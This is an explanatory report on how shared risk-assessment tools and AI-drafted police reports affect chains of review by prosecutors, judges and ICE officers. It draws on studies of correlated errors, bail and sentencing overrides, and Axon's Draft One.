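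The theorem doesn't apply directly to a chain, because the firms pick different people while reviewers look at the same case, and the incentives differ too. In the worked example, once the prosecutor uses the tool, the judge leaves about 12 errors without it and 20 with it. But the court might test the tool on a fresh sample of police errors, find that it cuts the misses from 40 to 31, and adopt it. That test would be misleading if a prosecutor with the same tool has already removed the errors it flags, because the judge doesn't see a fresh sample.

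### What reviewers share does not average out

People share blind spots even without software. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, offers a way to track these blind spots through several stages, which he calls a decision circuit. Each evaluator sees a candidate's true quality distorted by a constant bias and by noise that changes with each judgment. Part of the bias may be common to all evaluators or to members of the same panel. Each stage averages the scores, takes the highest score, passes every candidate above a threshold, or passes a fixed number of top candidates.

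When a panel averages its scores, the noise cancels but the shared bias does not. If k evaluators' biases have a correlation of ρ, the panel removes bias only as well as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent evaluators would. Twelve people with a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.1. Their average is much less noisy than one person's judgment, so it looks reliable while remaining almost as biased.

Someone who sits at two stages brings the same bias to both. A shared tool has a similar effect to the extent that reviewers follow it. Arbuzov's hiring example shows how shared bias changes the value of a final check. Each firm puts applicants through two panels of eight, and then either a new panel or a single executive makes the final selection. Arbuzov measures how much one group's share of hires varies from firm to firm, which reflects how much the group's chances depend on which evaluators a firm has.

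| Final decision | Spread when panel members' biases are independent | Spread when their correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| New panel of eight | 8.4 points | 17.5 points |
| One executive | 13.9 points | 15.0 points |

A third panel is a poor safeguard unless its members have different biases. When they are alike, the executive does slightly better, but only because the executive's decisions are noisier, which leads the firm to make worse hires.

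The circuit reproduces Sah and Stiglitz's error rates when evaluators have no bias and one particular kind of screening error. Arbuzov offers it as a possible explanation for 31 known patterns, but he compares its predictions with measured magnitudes for only one, the disagreement between conference review committees. The prediction was close (48.1%, against 49.5% observed in 2014), but the comparison didn't test the part of the model about bias. Nobody has yet estimated the bias terms from a real panel.

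Arbuzov's evaluators also never communicate, whereas a judge knows what the prosecutor decided. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulated teams of people and AI agents in which reviewers could copy each other. In one case with two reviewers, the records looked the same whether the reviewers agreed because of copying or because of shared errors. The difference matters because hiding the first judgment from the second reviewer prevents copying but doesn't prevent errors caused by a misleading file that both of them read.

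### The case for a single algorithm

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed, though they focus mainly on hiring.

Critics fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This reply is weak for courts, because nothing fixes the number of felony convictions. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that if every firm hired anyone above a set score, applicants would have better chances with separate algorithms. Hale is in much the same position as those applicants, since he needs only one reviewer to notice the mistake.

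Their objection to the independence assumption is more damaging. People make correlated errors too, because they share a culture, common biases and much of the same information. Hiring managers in general, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates. The worked example gave the unaided reviewers the benefit of full independence. If their misses had a correlation of ρ, two unaided reviews would leave

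0.4² + ρ(0.4 × 0.6)

of the errors. At a correlation of about 0.16, that comes to 20 errors in 100, as many as with the shared tool. Above 0.16, the tool is better even for two reviewers, provided they share no blind spots beyond the tool's advice. If they do, the figure with the tool rises as well.

A correlation of 0.16 between the misses of two lawyers who read the same police report would be unremarkable. The North Carolina prosecutors who took reports at face value probably missed many of the same errors. To judge whether a shared tool will harm its chain, an agency therefore needs to know how correlated its reviewers' misses already are, which their accuracy alone doesn't show.

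Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm can combine many sources. In their simulation of hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates made the best hires, firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. They are unsure whether pooling is practical, since someone has to pay to collect the information. In a chain, better sources would lower s, the share of errors that the tool endorses. If s fell from 0.3 to 0.2, two reviews would leave about 14 errors, fewer than the 16 without a tool. A flaw in a single algorithm may also be easier to find and fix than one spread across many.

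Another defense of shared tools is that firms can refuse a bad one, but a county can require its prosecutors and judges to use a tool, and a defendant can't take his case to a competing court. For hiring, Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that when firms choose freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss in its own hiring model and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare. Limits of this kind assume that total value can't be negative. Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases where bad hires had negative value, and in these the best possible total was positive but the total with a shared algorithm was negative.

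Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection may be that a shared system stops people from learning. If everyone passes over the options that look worst, nobody finds out which of them were good. The same could happen in pretrial detention, where a court that always detains people with a certain profile never sees how they would have behaved if released.

### Do shared AI errors reach people?

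An agency might hope to avoid shared errors by using a different model at each stage. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when that works. If a model gets a case wrong with probability q, then k models trained on independent data all get it wrong with probability qᵏ, as in the chain without a tool. Models trained on the same data can do much worse. If the data contain nobody from a small group, every model may fail on that group's members, and training more models on the same data won't help. When a failure comes from chance in the training procedure, retraining on the same data can help.

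Models from different companies also make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. By Arbuzov's formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Newer models have since replaced all three.

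Spiro then tested whether these shared errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The site's combined human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but the models were often right, and people also move toward the truth as news comes in. After Spiro adjusted for this, a 10-point gap between the models' answer and the earlier human forecast was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points toward the models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

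This is weak evidence that people resist shared AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that it would have needed about 500 questions instead of 179. The later human forecast was the first one recorded after February 1, 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only about two months, and the study used models released later to represent ChatGPT's advice. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

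Spiro found a hint that people had influenced the models, rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT, people overestimated the chance of events most in roughly the same subject areas where the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The comparison covers only five subject areas, but it fits the idea that models learn human biases from what people write. A model that learned this way would tend to endorse the errors people already make. Metaculus users also had to seek out an AI forecast, whereas Hale's prosecutor sees the recommendation before she opens the file.

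## Do judges and detention officers correct a tool's recommendations or follow them?

Officials do both, and how often they override a tool depends on their job and on whether the tool recommends leniency or harshness. Bail and sentencing judges override tools often, but a new recommendation still changes many of their decisions. Immigration officers almost never override a recommendation to detain. In the most detailed study of whether overrides are right, most judges made less accurate decisions when they departed from the tool, though one in ten did better than the tool. In a randomized trial elsewhere, the judge's own decisions were more accurate than the tool's.

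None of these researchers could see whether the police had made a mistake, so they could measure how strongly people respond to advice but not how many police mistakes go uncorrected.

### Kentucky adds advice to an existing score

Most agencies introduce a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, so researchers can't tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to isolate the effect of the recommendation in about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013.

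When someone was booked into a Kentucky jail, a pretrial officer filled in a 12-question checklist, added up the points and phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. A total of 0 to 5 points meant a low risk of missing court or being rearrested, 6 to 13 a moderate risk and 14 to 24 a high risk. Judges heard the risk level but not the points. On June 8, 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

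The advice was to waive money bail in 90% of cases, but judges had been waiving it in only 32%. To match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. Either cutoff is compatible with the same predictions, so the choice between them was a policy decision.

After the law took effect, judges waived money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants 15 percentage points more often, from a base of 31%. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law set no recommendation.

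Some of that increase could still have come from the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 points more likely to waive money bail for those just below it. Judges heard "moderate" for that group and "high" for the group above, which also had more defendants with a felony conviction. After the law the difference was 12.7 points, so the recommendation added at most 6.2 points.

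Defendants on both sides of the line between low and moderate risk received the same advice, so comparing them provides a check. The difference between them was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. Albright infers from this that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. The effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points after allowing for the other 20%. Judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants just above the line, so the effect is an increase of 30 to 40%. The figures from before the law cover less than three months and are noisy, but the recommendation clearly had an effect of its own.

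The checklist can also turn an earlier police decision into advice to a judge. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a plain-language account of Albright's study, reproduces the questions. A new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, more than any other answer. Someone with 7 points from other questions would move from moderate to high risk, and lose the recommendation for release, because of an earlier arrest that no court had yet examined. Even if that arrest was a mistake, the judge would be told over the phone only that the person was high risk.

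### Better predictions or less blame

Albright tests two theories of why a recommendation might change a judge's mind. In the first, it matters only because it tells the judge how risky the defendant is. Kentucky judges already had the risk level, so on this theory the new advice should have had no effect. In the second theory, the recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. With simplified letters, the judge in Albright's model requires money bail when

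pB > dC

where p is the chance of misconduct after release and B is the blame the judge would face for it. The chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail is d, and C is the cost to the judge of jailing someone.

Suppose a judge predicts a 20% chance of misconduct if she releases a defendant, and she would receive 10 units of blame for it. Her expected loss from releasing him is 2 units. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, and jailing him is a loss of 3 units to her, her expected loss from money bail is 1.5 units, so she requires it. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant misses court, she can point to the recommendation, so the blame falls to 7 units. Her expected loss from release is now 1.4 units, so she releases him, even though she still predicts a 20% chance of misconduct.

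The Kentucky results fit the second theory. Lenient decisions became more common at every score from 0 to 13, including among people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, but before the law, judges required money bail from about a third of them. Once the law recommended release without money bail, the share released that way rose by about 15 percentage points.

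McKay explains that bail decisions draw more blame when they release a defendant than when they jail one, because a crime committed after release is visible, while nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. Advice to release offsets some of the resulting pressure to detain, and advice to detain adds to it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee case in which a man released on low bail later killed someone, and critics of the district attorney pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

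Elections provide a further test because they temporarily make blame more damaging to judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterward. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the advice more often did little for public safety.

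Blame is the best available explanation, though Albright observed decisions and could not directly observe motives. The Kentucky advice came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it simply because they thought the legislature wanted them to. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason for disagreeing. These motives would also lead people to follow a recommendation that gave them no new information.

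If blame does explain much of the effect, a recommendation can encourage a correction as well as discourage one. A judge who suspects that an officer has overcharged someone risks less blame for acting on that suspicion when the tool recommends release.

The effect may also fade. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the Kentucky law, found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released. This is compatible with Albright's results, because waiving money bail doesn't increase releases when defendants could have paid it. Over time, judges returned toward their old habits, so an agency that measured deference in a tool's first year could easily overestimate how much would last.

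### Why Virginia judges spared young defendants

Overrides can also reflect disagreement about what a sentence is for. In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending that low scorers be kept out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants who scored just low enough to receive the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges still incarcerated more than half of the defendants who received the recommendation.

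Judges departed from the advice most consistently for young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so defendants under 23 tended to score high. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and their sentences would have become 53% longer relative to older defendants' sentences. The actual relative increases were 4 percentage points and 12%.

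These young defendants were correctly scored as more likely to offend again. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they seem less blameworthy, while the tool counted age only as a risk factor. Judges could therefore accept its prediction and still reject its recommendation. This kind of disagreement would be harder to notice if a model showed only its recommendation, because the judge might not know that age had raised the score.

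Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, partly because judges were lenient toward young people and would not use age, one of its main predictors, as the tool did. Their simulations in the version published in 2024 suggest that strict adherence to the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences but reduced incarceration overall, keeping out of prison some people whom judges sent there.

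Judges also seemed to use the nonviolent score less over time. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports that practice varied widely from judge to judge even when the tool was well established, and that the judges surveyed were divided over whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders supports the blame explanation. It authorized longer sentences for people with high scores and did not provide for shorter ones for people with low scores. Yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell overall after the state adopted it. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers suggest, though they didn't test this directly, that a low score protected judges from political blame for leniency they had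 previously considered too risky. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

### ICE removes the option to release

Immigration detention is closer to a full chain of decisions, because an officer and then a supervisor respond to the same recommendation. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes the process. After US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) takes a person into custody, it has 48 hours to make a first decision about detention. Software called the Risk Classification Assessment combines database records with an interview to rate the person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public. The officer agrees or disagrees with its recommendation and explains any disagreement. A supervisor reviews the recommendation and the officer's response,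 then makes ICE's final decision. Many detainees can challenge that decision before an immigration judge, but they may wait weeks or months in detention.

The tool could originally recommend detention without bond, detention with the chance of bond, release, or referral to a supervisor. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015. On June 5, 2017, it removed release as well, so the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The tool also began referring cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and more than nine in ten of its recommendations were for detention.

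*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers could still order a release, and they departed from detention recommendations slightly more often than before. But supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered a release against the tool's advice.

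At ICE, supervisors more often overturned an officer's correct judgment that someone could safely go home than corrected a wrongful decision to detain. In these cases, the supervisor was looking at the same recommendation to detain that the officer had rejected. In the previous section's model, later reviewers could miss errors but never restored one that an earlier reviewer had corrected, so the model would underestimate the harm from shared advice at ICE.

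Hausman is cautious about how much of the fall to attribute to the missing recommendation, because ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores on the same day and the data can't separate the two effects. The new administration also wanted more detention, and supervisors may have been enforcing that policy rather than deferring to software. A gradual change in attitudes probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the drop in June was sudden. Hausman interprets the change as a policy decision that the agency carried out through a software change the public could not see.

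An ICE spokesperson quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* said that deportation officers always make the final custody decision. The number of releases halved even though officers formally kept this discretion.

Hausman also compares how often officials in different settings reject lenient and harsh advice.

| Setting | Overrides of advice to be lenient | Overrides of advice to be harsh |
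|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost none |
| Bail judges, in a study Hausman cites | 12% | Over half |
| Virginia sentencing judges | 57% | 27% |

These rates also depend on how strict or lenient each tool is, because officials have more to reject when the advice is extreme. But ICE officers almost never override advice to detain, and Hausman knows of no other setting where this is true. The reason may be that ICE officers answer to their supervisors, whereas judges are independent. Fear of being blamed for a release would also discourage officers from overriding, and we can't tell from the data which matters more.

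The ICE officers had relevant information, because the software asked them to record special vulnerabilities such as serious illness, pregnancy or being a child's only carer. In the New York area, which Koulish and Evans studied, ICE was holding about 85% of people with a recorded vulnerability without bond by 2019. That figure includes people whom the law required ICE to detain, about a third of all cases in the area, so officers could not have released everyone. For the rest, officers could see a sign of a possible mistake on the screen, but they lacked a reason to act on it, or supervisors who would let the decision stand.

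The tool continued to influence decisions under the next president. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, an inspector general's audit found that ICE released just 3% of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In a sample of those releases, officers and supervisors had not properly justified 71%, though a poorly documented release may still be the right decision. The auditors sampled only releases, so the 71% doesn't measure how often ICE detained people without good reason. An officer reading the audit would learn that it is safer to follow the tool than to release someone it recommends detaining.

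### Officers' objections change the tool

Officers also influenced the software. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analyzed 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the tool. The Obama administration had hoped the tool would nudge officers to detain fewer low-risk people. But officers and supervisors objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, which Koulish and Calvo interpret as a preference for harsher outcomes.

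ICE responded by adding, removing and reweighting the tool's risk factors so that officers would disagree with it less. According to Koulish and Evans, one set of changes in December 2013 adjusted the scoring to reduce conflicts with supervisors' final decisions. The 2021 version of *The Human Factor* reports that officers' dissent contributed to more punitive scoring rules. Changes in national enforcement priorities also shaped the tool.

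ICE officers' objections to the tool's recommendations varied for reasons unrelated to the individual cases. That makes overrides harder to treat as reports of errors, although officers who keep rejecting a recommendation may see something the tool overlooks. As the 2016 election approached, officers' rate of dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% while the algorithm stayed the same. The rate also varied with the day of the week. In the days after the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, Koulish and Calvo detected a change in how harshly officers treated low-risk ratings.

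The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2017. Koulish and Evans found that officers in New York began rejecting release recommendations in February, shortly after Trump's inauguration and four months before ICE removed the option to recommend release. The removal made what many officers were already doing the official advice. It also made the practice harder to see in the records, because officers who detained low-risk people no longer had to record a disagreement.

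Editing a tool to reduce overrides therefore weakens it as a check. Its developers may report that officers now agree with it more, but some of that agreement is there because the edits moved the tool closer to the officers' earlier views.

### Are the overrides right?

Judging an override requires comparing it with what would have happened without it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to make this comparison for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that had long used a risk tool.

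They first separated skill from leniency, because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she predicts it well. They compared each judge with a hypothetical court that releases the same share of defendants but chooses them strictly by risk score. If a judge releases 70 defendants out of 100, the hypothetical court releases the 70 with the lowest scores. If the judge's 70 commit more misconduct than the court's, she has chosen the wrong people to release.

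The judge will have detained some of those 70, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by using the fact that defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a given score, the misconduct rate for those released is 14% for judges who release 80% and 15% for judges who release 90%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone below the score gives an estimate of 16%. If the misconduct rate among the first judge's 70 releases was 18%, her overrides made the result 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm's.

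On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the real judges, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while Angelova and colleagues found that the other 10% made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have reduced misconduct by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The results were similar with different methods of extending the line and different definitions of misconduct.

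The two groups of judges had much the same backgrounds, political affiliations and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors, including race, than the better judges did, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

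These results seriously weaken any general defense of overrides. If they hold elsewhere, a rule that made judges follow the tool would reduce misconduct without jailing more people. But it would also prevent the few judges who improve on the tool from overriding it, and an office could not identify those judges from their override rates. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides will suit every judge.

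### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached a less favorable conclusion about the tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomized whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment at a defendant's first court hearing. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula converts the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or release the defendant without it.

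The judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Seeing it did not make decisions more accurate, because the changes improved some decisions and worsened others by roughly the same amount.

Random assignment shows the effect of giving the judge the advice, since the hearings with and without it are otherwise alike. It does not show how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved without bail, so the researchers calculated the range of results the data allowed for the tool acting alone. They could still conclude that the tool would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. A large language model they tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse. The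 analysis uses interim data and covers only first arrests.

The two studies seem to contradict each other partly because they measure different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County's formula issued them, and when the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. A score can rank people well and still lead to bad recommendations if the cutoff is set in the wrong place. Differences between the two tools and the judges using them probably matter too.

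Dane County's judge was therefore right, by the trial's definition of a correct decision, to reject much of the tool's advice. The result suggests that a human check can be worth keeping even when the tool is based on sound statistics. It gives less support to the fear that judges will simply follow a recommendation, because most of the disagreements remained after a change of 5.6 points.

### Who benefits from leniency

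Overrides can be accurate on average and still favor one group. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. If heavy policing had inflated Black defendants' records, as Shaffer suspects happened in North Carolina, overrides that corrected for it should have favored Black defendants, but the Virginia judges favored white defendants.

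The tool's statewide effect on racial disparities was too small to detect, although Stevenson and Doleac could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the tool, the gap between Black and white defendants grew, partly because judges were unevenly lenient and partly because Black defendants had higher scores to begin with. Because of those higher scores, following the tool more closely would not have solved the problem. The researchers' simulations suggest that full compliance might have widened racial disparities slightly, though that result is not robust.

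Hausman also cites evidence that judges in criminal bail cases often set a high bond when the tool predicts little risk, particularly for Black defendants. ICE's records don't include race, so he could not test whether the same was true there. In at least one child-welfare agency, however, workers' overrides have reduced racial disparities. To learn whether its staff are compensating for bias or adding to it, an agency has to compare overrides for people with the same score, and look at lenient and harsh overrides separately.

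### Predicting misconduct and correcting the police

Angelova and colleagues and Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate decisions by what defendants do after release. Bail law justifies that standard, because judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. But neither team could tell whether the police had arrested the right person or chosen the right charge.

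Suppose Daniel Hale's case reaches a bail judge before a prosecutor has corrected it. The tool counts his felony charge and recommends detention. The judge reads the partner's note, realizes that Hale walked through a broken door, and releases him. Hale then misses a court date because he can't get time off work. In the data, her decision counts as a mistaken override of a correct recommendation. If she had believed the officer's report and detained him, the same method would count her decision as accurate, since he would have missed the date if released.

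Rearrest is as imperfect a measure here as it was in the North Carolina research. Suppose a judge rightly gives less weight to an old drug conviction from a heavily policed neighborhood. The defendant may still be rearrested sooner than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way, and the judge's correction would then look like a bad prediction.

Judges who corrected for exaggerated charges would also predict misconduct better than a tool that used the charges as filed, if police exaggerated often and this made people look more dangerous than they were. The poor record of most overrides is therefore some evidence that bail judges don't make this correction often or well. The evidence is weak because the current charge may hardly affect the score. In Kentucky, a serious felony charge added only 1 point out of a possible 24, so a judge who spotted every inflated charge would barely have improved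 on the tool's predictions.

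## What happens when AI drafts police reports, matches faces and recommends charges?

The risk tools used in Kentucky, in Virginia and at ICE gave officials advice about a case file, whereas newer AI tools help write the file. Prosecutors and judges learn what happened mainly from the police report, so these newer tools can weaken a later check even if nobody at that stage consults a model.

None of the experiments so far follows a real case from the AI draft to the prosecutor's decision, so the evidence comes in pieces.

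### From body-camera audio to a signed report

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. In 2025 the digital rights group EFF studied user manuals and public records to work out how it operates. A version of ChatGPT turns the speech in the officer's body-camera audio into a draft report. The system does not process the video. It leaves bracketed placeholders where the officer is encouraged to add what he saw, though he can delete them without adding anything. He corrects any mistakes, signs a statement that he has reviewed the draft, and copies the text into the department's records. A supervisor reviews the report before it goes to the prosecutor.

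The model also receives instructions written by the vendor. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for justice professionals, the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams objects that neither the officer nor the department can see them. The instructions might affect how the model treats a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening. EFF says a model could turn this into agreement or even a confession. The ACLU (2024) cites customer reports that Draft One does worse with long interviews, pursuits and noisy scenes.

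Suppose the officer who arrested Daniel Hale uses Draft One. The officer's microphone recorded Hale's protest that he was only getting out of the rain, but the shop's owner explained the broken lock to the officer's partner, out of the microphone's range. The draft leaves a blank for how Hale got in, and the officer fills it in by writing that Hale forced the lock. A prosecutor who knows that the report began as a recording may trust that sentence more than an ordinary officer's account, although nothing on the recording supports it. If she reads the draft instead of watching the footage, she also loses the independent check that cameras gave prosecutors in North Carolina.

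The same tool could also have helped Hale. If it had also processed the partner's recording, the owner's explanation might have appeared on the first page of the file instead of the fourth. Fortune (2024) quoted an Oklahoma City sergeant who called his AI draft "100% accurate" and better than anything he could have written. The draft included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing.

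### Supervisors notice a problem and approve the report

After the officer, a supervisor is the first person who can catch a mistake in the draft. Adams and his colleagues tested how well supervisors review reports, using 80 from a randomized trial, including 20 that officers had written with Draft One. The 92 reviewers were all sergeants or above and had approved reports for an average of almost 22 years. They made 354 evaluations without being told which reports involved AI, and when asked to guess, they did no better than a coin flip.

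The supervisors rated the two kinds of report about equally overall but gave the AI-assisted ones lower marks for accuracy. In a summary that the ACLU published, Adams reported that perceived accuracy fell from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th. The supervisors also found the AI-assisted reports less complete in one respect, where a tool that works only from a transcript is bound to miss things. Yet they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%. They were hardly rubber-stamping, since they sent back most reports, but their approval decisions did not screen out the weaknesses they had noticed.

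The accuracy result is less certain than its p-value of 0.038 suggests, because accuracy was one of six qualities that the reviewers rated. If AI made no difference and the six ratings were independent, at least one would show a gap this large about a fifth of the time. The AI-assisted reports scored worse on all six, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But a reviewer who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything, so the six ratings are not separate pieces of evidence. An experienced sergeant can also judge a report accurate when it is wrong.

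Axon responds to worries about errors by saying that an officer must review and approve every report, as Police Magazine noted when the product came out. The company also says that prosecutors and defense lawyers have welcomed the better quality of the reports. But careful review takes time, and Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to save time. Its marketing promised to cut report-writing time by 82%. In a randomized trial at a New Hampshire department, Adams and his colleagues found no time savings, although about half of the officers who used the tool believed it had saved them time. That mismatch is a reason to be careful with the roughly 22 minutes per report that officers claimed to save in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of another tool.

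Adams told KQED that the trial covered one agency and one outcome, and that he could not yet explain the result. If officers used the time they saved on typing to check the draft, that is good for accuracy. But a department that bought the tool to save time would then have a reason to discourage checking.

### What the officer remembers

A prosecutor who doubts a report can question the officer. This check works only if the officer's memory is independent of the report, and an AI draft may change what the officer remembers.

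In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information. They then took memory tests and described their impressions of the incident. The false information made participants' memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

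The researchers also tested two safeguards: having people actively look for errors in the report, and having them watch body-camera footage. They describe these as largely effective in the journal article but as partial protection in a conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* Even if the safeguards work in an experiment, busy officers may not have time to use them.

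The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there may remember it better. The experiment compared accurate AI reports with inaccurate ones, so it does not show that an AI's mistakes distort memory more than a colleague's would. But officers who write their own reports don't usually read someone else's version first. If an officer comes to remember a mistake in the draft as fact, he will confirm it when the prosecutor calls, and she will count his answer as a second source.

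Adams and Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argue in the podcast that officers remember an event better if they write about it than if they review a machine's account. Adams suggests that officers start with their own notes or dictation, use the model to organize them, and then edit every sentence. Quinn's worst case is an officer who says under cross-examination that the AI wrote the report and he signed it.

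### When the first draft disappears

Testing that officer's excuse would require the original draft, but when EFF investigated, Draft One discarded drafts as soon as the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF responds that a word-processor draft has one author, whereas Axon's software writes the first version of these reports and the officer edits it.

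Without the draft, a defense lawyer cannot show whether a false sentence came from the software or the officer, and a supervisor cannot tell whether the officer changed anything. Axon told a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers bypass safeguards against submitting unread drafts on at least three occasions. Researchers also need the drafts, because comparing them with final reports and recordings is the most direct way to measure what share of the software's errors officers catch. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce a list of the reports that officers had written with Draft One.

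The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any police narrative produced with AI, though it hopes to rely on such reports in the future. Two states have instead regulated the practice. According to EFF, Utah's SB 180 requires a notice on any report that contains AI-generated text and requires the officer to certify that he checked the report for accuracy. A prosecutor in Utah therefore learns that AI wrote some of the report but not which parts.

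California's SB 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires police reports drafted with AI to disclose that on every page, according to the police trade site Police1. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, a law firm's guide for public agencies, explains that departments must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the tool and which recording it drew on. It also explains that only the signed report, not the draft, counts as the officer's statement. An analysis prepared for the California Assembly lists associations of police chiefs and officers among the bill's opponents.

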